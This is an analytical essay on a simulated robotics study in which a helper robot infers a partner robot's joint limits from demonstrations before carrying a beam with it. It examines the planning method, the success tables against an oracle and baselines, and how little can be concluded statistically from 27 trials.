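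In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), the observer chooses the tasks. After each round of demonstrations, the algorithm fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates where the boundary of the forbidden region lies and how uncertain each part of the estimate is. It samples several plausible boundaries from this model and finds the most uncertain point on each. It then chooses a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that the best path between them should touch the true boundary there. The demonstrator performs the task, and the algorithm adds the result to its data.

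In simulations and a test with a real seven-jointed arm, this algorithm recovered the unknown constraints more accurately than one that picked starts and goals at random. The constraints were obstacles and similar regions, and the demonstrator worked alone.

A helper unsure about its partner's first joint could use the same idea before joining a carrying team. It could ask the two robots to carry the beam along a route where turning that joint quickly would save a lot of time. Asking would also be safer than testing the partner directly, since the demonstrator may already know how to carry a beam with this partner and the helper doesn't. Ye and colleagues' helper can't make such requests because the demonstration tasks are fixed.

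### When the demonstrator does not behave as predicted

The behavioural model assumes that the demonstrator knows the partner's limits, because it predicts the demonstrator's actions from what the limited partner is likely to do. A demonstrator new to the partner might not compensate at all. In the worked example, a demonstrator takes the direct route 20% of the time beside a limited partner and 70% of the time beside a healthy one. If an uninformed demonstrator took the direct route beside a limited partner, the helper's belief in the limit would fall from 50% to 26%, whereas the partner's action alone would have raised it to 56%.

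In the experiments, the demonstrations come from the same behavioural model that the helper uses to interpret them. That excludes this kind of mismatch and makes the low errors easier to achieve.

There is some evidence that people behave as the model predicts after practice. Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun (2021), in *Bounded rational response equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions*, had pairs of people push robotic handles towards a target. The resistance each person felt depended on how far sideways both had moved their handles. The forces followed the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by "defecting" whatever the other does, although both do better if neither defects than if both do. The three versions of the game differed in how much the first player lost by not defecting.

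Perfectly rational players would defect in all three versions. The soft-response model instead predicts that the first player will defect more often when the alternative is worse and that the second player's behaviour won't change, which is how the pairs behaved.

But players began each 40-trial version by choosing either side about equally often, then shifted towards defecting over roughly the next ten trials. A helper that watched a newly formed team would see some of this learning period, when the demonstrator's actions reflect its incomplete knowledge of its partner.

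Lindig-León and colleagues also found that the model fitted better when it included the players' initial tendencies, such as the first player's tendency to avoid the corners of the workspace. Ye and colleagues' model instead starts with equal probabilities for all available actions. If a demonstrator swings wide with every partner, the helper could mistake this habit for compensation and infer a limit that doesn't exist.

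### Separating the actions of two robots that hold the same object

A robot watching from across a room would also struggle to tell what each member of the team is doing. In the fixed-arm setting, each arm proposes a velocity, but the beam moves at a single velocity. Suppose the simulator averages the two proposals. Proposals of 2 and 6 centimetres per second would then produce the same motion as two proposals of 4. Ye and colleagues give the helper both proposals, but a camera would show only the beam moving at 4 centimetres per second.

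People who hold an object together face a similar ambiguity. In *Force sharing and other collaborative strategies in a dyadic force perception task* (2018), Tatti and Baud-Bovy had 16 pairs of people hold the two ends of a bar while a machine pushed it gently towards one of them. A panel stopped them from seeing each other's hands. They had to keep the bar still and judge which way the machine was pushing.

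The force on each person's hand depends on what the other person does. If the machine pushes with 1 newton, each person may resist half of it, or one may resist all of it while the other feels nothing. Tatti and Baud-Bovy found that pairs often divided the force very unequally, which left one person with no useful information from it. Some of these people still judged the force's direction better than chance, because the partner bearing the force passed on this information by moving the bar.

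A real helper could reduce the ambiguity by reading force sensors in both grippers or by receiving the demonstrator's commands. If it knew how the two robots' commands combine to move the beam, it could work out the partner's commands from the demonstrator's commands and the beam's motion. If it saw only the beam's motion, it would have to consider every way the two robots could have produced it, and would find it much harder to recognise when the demonstrator was compensating.

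## How close planning with inferred limits comes to the oracle

After watching the demonstrator, the helper takes over its end of the beam. The partner has the same slow joint as before, but the task is new, and obstacles block the direct path to the goal. The demonstrations contain no route around the obstacles, so the helper must plan one from what it inferred about the partner's joints. Ye and colleagues compare the helper with an oracle that runs the same planner but knows the true limits.

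### Searching for a plan by repeated guessing

The planner uses the cross-entropy method, which starts with random guesses and then concentrates on the better ones. Walker, Frisch and Hanebeck (2025), in *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples*, describe what a controller does each time it has to act:

1. Draw a number of random plans, each a sequence of actions for the next few steps.
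2. Simulate every plan and score the result.
3. Keep the best few, called the elites.
4. Draw new plans around the average of the elites, with a spread that matches theirs, and repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.
5. Carry out only the first action of the best plan.
6. Observe the new state and start again.

This is model predictive control, in which the controller plans several steps, takes the first and plans again. Each new plan starts from where the beam actually is, so the controller can correct for surprises.

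In a simplified example, the helper only chooses how fast to swing the beam sideways past a post, and a faster swing leaves more room. It samples speeds of 2, 5, 9 and 12 centimetres per second. A planner that assumes a healthy partner keeps 9 and 12 and centres the next round on 10.5. A planner that uses the actual limit of 6 on the partner's end rejects 9 and 12 and keeps 2 and 5. It centres the next round on 3.5 and may then find a speed just below 6.

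### How the inferred limit restricts the partner's predicted moves

The beam's motion depends on both robots, so the planner has to predict the partner's action at each step of a plan. It considers only actions the partner could perform under the inferred limit. It then moves the simulated beam, repeats the prediction for the next step, and scores progress towards the goal. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, a planner that ignores the limit chooses a natural-looking pose that the partner cannot reach, while a planner that uses the inferred limit finds one that works.

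With the arms, the planner also checks each motion for collisions and for poses the robots cannot reach. If a motion fails a check, the planner treats it as impossible instead of replacing it with the nearest motion that would work. It therefore rejects even a plan that exceeds the slow joint's limit only slightly.

In the rod and fixed-arm settings, the planner considers several candidate limits and the helper's belief in each. If the helper assigns a 70% probability to the first joint being slow and 30% to the third, the planner can favour a route that spares both. In the mobile setting, the planner uses only the highest-scoring candidate, so it cannot hedge against that candidate being wrong.

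The helper's belief about its partner comes entirely from the demonstrations. If the beam lags during the new task, the helper replans from the beam's new position but keeps the same belief. The blind planner also replans without changing its fixed assumption, and can repeat the same mistake until it runs out of actions.

### Success on the obstacle tasks

Each setting has three test limits and three new tasks with obstacles. Ye and colleagues ran every combination with three random seeds, for 27 trials per agent in each setting. A trial succeeds if the beam reaches the goal within a set number of actions. The table gives their percentages as numbers of trials.

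| Agent | Rod | Fixed arms | Mobile arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 26 (96.3%) | 24 (88.9%) | 19 (70.4%) |
| Helper | 25 (92.6%) | 23 (85.2%) | 17 (63.0%) |
| Planner using CE-CM-Div's estimates | 15 (55.6%) | 12 (44.4%) | 10 (37.0%) |
| Capability-blind planner | 14 (51.9%) | 0 (0%) | 7 (25.9%) |
| Behavioural cloning | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |

With the rod, the helper gained 11 trials over the blind planner and the oracle gained 12, so the helper closed 92% of the gap. It closed 96% with the fixed arms (23 of 24 trials) and 83% with the mobile arms (10 of 12).

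The blind planner makes a different assumption in each setting. With the rod, it assumes that the partner can push in any direction. With the fixed arms, it plans from the prior over candidate limits, and with the mobile arms, it assumes one standard combination of base and arm limits. The fixed-arm assumption seems to have been particularly unhelpful, because the blind planner failed there even without obstacles. In that setting, the estimates from Tisnikar and colleagues' CE-CM-Div were no more accurate than always answering "no restriction", but a planner using them succeeded 12 times.

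The helper still closes most of the gap to the oracle when the baseline is CE-CM-Div's planner instead of the blind planner, whose score of zero makes the 96% look suspicious. It closes 91% of the gap with the rod, 92% with the fixed arms and 78% with the mobile arms.

Behavioural cloning trains a neural network to copy the demonstrator's actions, without a planner or any estimate of the partner's limits. Those actions already suit the partner, so copying them can work on a similar task. Copying fails when the beam has to go around an obstacle. But the network learned from only eight demonstrations, none with obstacles, so this comparison rules out simple copying but not imitation learning in general.

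Ye and colleagues also ran an obstacle-free task as a control, with nine trials per agent in each setting.

| Agent | Rod | Fixed arms | Mobile arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Helper | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Planner using CE-CM-Div's estimates | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Capability-blind planner | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Behavioural cloning | 6 | 2 | 6 |

The blind planner never failed with the rod in trials without obstacles, but it failed in 13 of 27 trials with them. A partner with a narrow range of pushes can apparently still help move a rod across open floor. Obstacles leave the pair fewer routes, and the blind planner may choose one that the partner cannot follow.

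### Efficiency

An agent could match the oracle's success rate while wandering around much more. Ye and colleagues therefore give each failed trial an efficiency score of 0 and each successful trial a score of

reference number of actions / larger of (actions taken, reference number)

The reference number comes from a trajectory that respects the partner's true limit. If the reference number is 20 and the robots take 25 actions, the score is 20/25, or 0.8.

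On the obstacle tasks, the helper averaged 72.0% with the rod (76.0% for the oracle), 31.1% with the fixed arms (31.3%) and 34.5% with the mobile arms (38.4%). Dividing these scores by the success rates gives the average efficiency of the successful trials alone, which is 78%, 37% and 55% for the helper and 79%, 35% and 55% for the oracle. The helper is therefore about as efficient as the oracle when it gets the beam to the goal.

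The blind planner's successful rod trials were more efficient than either, at about 86%, probably because it succeeded mainly on the easier trials.

### How little one or two trials can establish

The helper failed one more trial than the oracle with the rod, one more with the fixed arms and two more with the mobile arms. Its results varied by as much between runs that differed only in their random seed. With the mobile arms, for example, the reported standard error implies five, five and seven successes out of nine trials in its three runs.

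*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example of how to interpret results from so few trials. One robot policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17. If every success rate is assumed equally likely beforehand, the second policy has an 11% chance of being the better one. By the same calculation, the chance that the helper's true success rate is higher than the oracle's is 31% with the rod, 35% with the fixed arms and 29% with the mobile arms. Knowing less should not make a helper do better, so these figures mainly reflect how hard it is to distinguish the two with 27 trials.

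All the agents faced the same limits, tasks and seeds, so they can also be compared trial by trial. The standard method, McNemar's test, uses only the trials in which one agent succeeded and the other failed, and checks whether those wins are split more unevenly than coin tosses would be. If the oracle won two such trials in the mobile setting and lost none, that would be like tossing two heads in a row, which happens a quarter of the time. The oracle would need at least six wins and no losses to pass the usual 5% threshold, so an oracle gap of fewer than six trials, or 22 percentage points, could not have been statistically significant in this experiment.

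Other researchers' calculations suggest how many trials would be enough:

- *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) puts the requirement for detecting a 20-point difference at 57 matched pairs of trials.
- According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. By the same method, the mobile gap of 7.4 points would take more than 600.
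- For a difference of 5 points, Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, gives a range of 600 to 1,500 matched trials.

Twenty-seven trials is not unusually few for this field. Arkhangelskiy reports that most published evaluations of one common kind of robot policy use fewer than 25 per condition. But those evaluations use real robots, which someone has to reset after every attempt. Simulated trials are easier to repeat, and *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) ran 200 per task in one of its simulated comparisons.

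Running more seeds would only partly solve the problem, because the 27 trials cover nine combinations of limit and task, and repeating them would reveal little about other combinations. The results for the controls are even less precise. Nine successes in nine attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28%, according to a formula in *Physical AI*. *RoboLab* (2026) puts the margin of error for a success rate near 50% at about 30 percentage points either way with ten trials, so CE-CM-Div's five successes in nine trials give only a rough estimate of its success rate.

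The inconclusive difference between the helper and the oracle doesn't show that they are equally good. If we treat the trials as independent, an approximate 95% interval for the mobile oracle gap runs from 18 points in the helper's favour to 32 points in the oracle's. The shares of the gap closed are also imprecise. One more success with the rod would have raised the helper's share from 92% to 100%, and one more failure would have lowered it to 83%, so the order of the three settings means very little.

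The evidence for the gains over the blind planner is much stronger. Under the same independence assumption, the 95% interval for the success rate with the fixed arms is 68–94% for the helper and 0–12% for the blind planner. With the rod, the intervals are 77–98% and 34–69%. With the mobile arms, they barely overlap (44–78% and 13–45%), but a difference can be real even when the intervals overlap, as *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* points out. Fisher's exact test, which compares the 17 successes with the 7 directly, gives a probability of about 1% that chance alone would produce a difference this large.

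### Why the oracle also fails

The oracle failed one trial with the rod, three with the fixed arms and eight with the mobile arms. It had the partner's true limits, so these failures must have other causes. One possible cause is how much the planner can search before each action.

| Setting | Steps ahead | Plans per round | Elites | Rounds | Plans tried per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rod | 32 | 64 | 8 | 3 | 192 |
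| Fixed arms | 4 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 32 |
| Mobile arms | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The mobile planner runs the cross-entropy method for only one round, so it never refines its guesses. It draws four plans, picks the best and carries out that plan's first action. Each robot in that environment has 1,281 possible motions per step, which allows about 2.7 trillion four-step sequences. Many of these are nearly the same, but four is still a very small sample. Ye and colleagues chose the search settings so that planning would take about as long in each of the three environments, and did not report how the oracle would do with a larger search.

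Walker and colleagues tested controllers on two standard control problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and swinging a pole upright on a cart. The controllers searched in three rounds per action, trying between 20 and 300 plans in each round. They generally did worse with fewer plans, and on the hill even 300 plans did not match the results with 10,000. The smallest search tried 60 plans per action, 15 times as many as the mobile planner.

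A short horizon can also be a handicap. To get around a wide obstacle, the robots may first have to move the beam away from the goal. If this detour brings the beam closer to the goal only after six steps, a planner that looks four steps ahead predicts only the added distance, and may keep the beam pressed against the obstacle. The rod planner looks 32 steps ahead, and its oracle hardly ever failed.

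The obstacle-free controls support this explanation. The oracle succeeded in all nine trials in every setting, so even the smallest search was adequate for simple carrying. It may not have been adequate for efficient carrying, since with the fixed arms the oracle averaged only 44.8% efficiency on the controls, despite knowing the limits and having no obstacles to avoid. The comparison between settings is less clear because the mobile task is also harder in itself, as the planner has to position two bases as well as two arms.

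The partner's behaviour is another source of error, because the partner acts at the same moment as the helper and usually, but not always, chooses the better action. If the planner predicts each of the partner's moves correctly 95% of the time, it predicts all of the next four correctly 81% of the time, but all of the next 32 only 19%. Replanning after every action limits the effect of wrong predictions, except when a single wrong move pushes the beam into a position that is hard to get out of.

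### Planning failures and inference failures

The helper failed twice with the rod, four times with the fixed arms and ten times with the mobile arms, while the oracle failed once, three times and eight times. Better information might therefore have prevented four of the helper's 16 failures, so most seem to have come from planning. This is only a rough estimate, because the two agents may have failed on different trials, and Ye and colleagues do not say which trials each agent failed.

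The errors in the estimated limits support the same conclusion. With the fixed arms, the helper got about one entry wrong across the three test cases. If it had missed a limit that mattered on every route, it would have failed most of the trials for that case, but it failed only one more trial than the oracle overall. Perhaps the wrong entry was a limit the partner didn't have, or the obstacle tasks rarely needed that joint. The planner may also have kept the true limit as a less likely candidate.

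Worse estimates caused many more failures. With the same planner, using CE-CM-Div's estimates instead of the oracle's knowledge led to 11 more failures with the rod, 12 more with the fixed arms and 9 more with the mobile arms.

A weak planner can also hide inference errors. If the planner cannot find a way around an obstacle even with the true limits, the accuracy of the helper's estimate makes no difference. This could have happened in up to eight of the 27 mobile trials. With a better planner, the oracle would succeed more often, and the helper would match it only if its estimates were good enough. Running both agents with a larger search would show whether the gap between them grows or shrinks.

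### Assumptions that could widen the gap

The helper knows how the robots choose their actions, the goal of each demonstration and how the beam responds. It observes everything, and the true limit is always among the candidates it considers. Ye and colleagues say they made these assumptions deliberately, to study inference and coordination without other sources of uncertainty, and they call relaxing them an important next step. This is a sensible start, since an oracle gap would be hard to interpret if everything else were uncertain too. But no experiment has yet relaxed the assumptions one at a time, so any ranking of their importance is a judgement.

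The behavioural model is probably the most important. The same model generates the demonstrations, supplies the training data for the helper's networks and controls the partner during the new task, so the helper is never wrong about how its partner makes decisions. A demonstrator that was new to the partner or had habits of its own would mislead the helper but not the oracle, which doesn't have to interpret demonstrations.

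Research on inferring what people want from their behaviour has examined this kind of mistake. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small error in the assumed model of human behaviour can, in contrived cases, make the inferred goal arbitrarily wrong. They also identify reasonable conditions under which the error in the goal grows only in proportion to the error in the model. In simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed inference much more than the irrationality itself did. The default model there, like the one in the beam experiments, makes better actions exponentially more likely. For example, a person may settle for a small reward nearby because they do not look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. An observer using the default model would conclude that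 the person values the two rewards almost equally.

These studies infer goals, not physical limits. The closest evidence about limits comes from Tisnikar and colleagues, whose original method was far less accurate with people than with simulated cooks. If the beam helper's estimates also became that much less accurate with people, it could lose most of its advantage over the blind planner.

The list of candidates is probably the next most important assumption. With the fixed arms, each joint restriction is either present or absent, so the list has no entry for a joint that is slightly slow. Suppose the listed restriction halves a joint's speed, but wear has slowed the real joint by only a third. Once the partner moves that joint faster than half speed, the helper's consistency check removes the candidate with the right joint restricted, leaving only a healthy arm or a fault elsewhere. *Choice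 Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies a related mistake, in which a robot is wrong about which options a person had. Some versions did little harm, but in the worst case the robot concluded the opposite of the truth.

Partial observation would probably widen the gap as well, because the demonstrator's compensation is much harder to recognise from the beam's motion alone. Uncertainty about the goals of the demonstrations would probably also widen it, since the oracle does not need to know those goals.

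All of Ye and colleagues' trials took place in simulation. A real gripper can slip and a real beam can bend, and every plan relies on predicting how the robots and the beam will move. Errors in those predictions would affect the oracle as well as the agent that infers its partner's limits. Both would probably fail more often on real robots, but the gap between them might not grow.

The three fixed-arm cases use only two of the 18 single restrictions on the candidate list, and the other 16 could widen or narrow the gap with the oracle. Some may be harder to detect from the same eight demonstrations, and others may hardly affect a carrying task.
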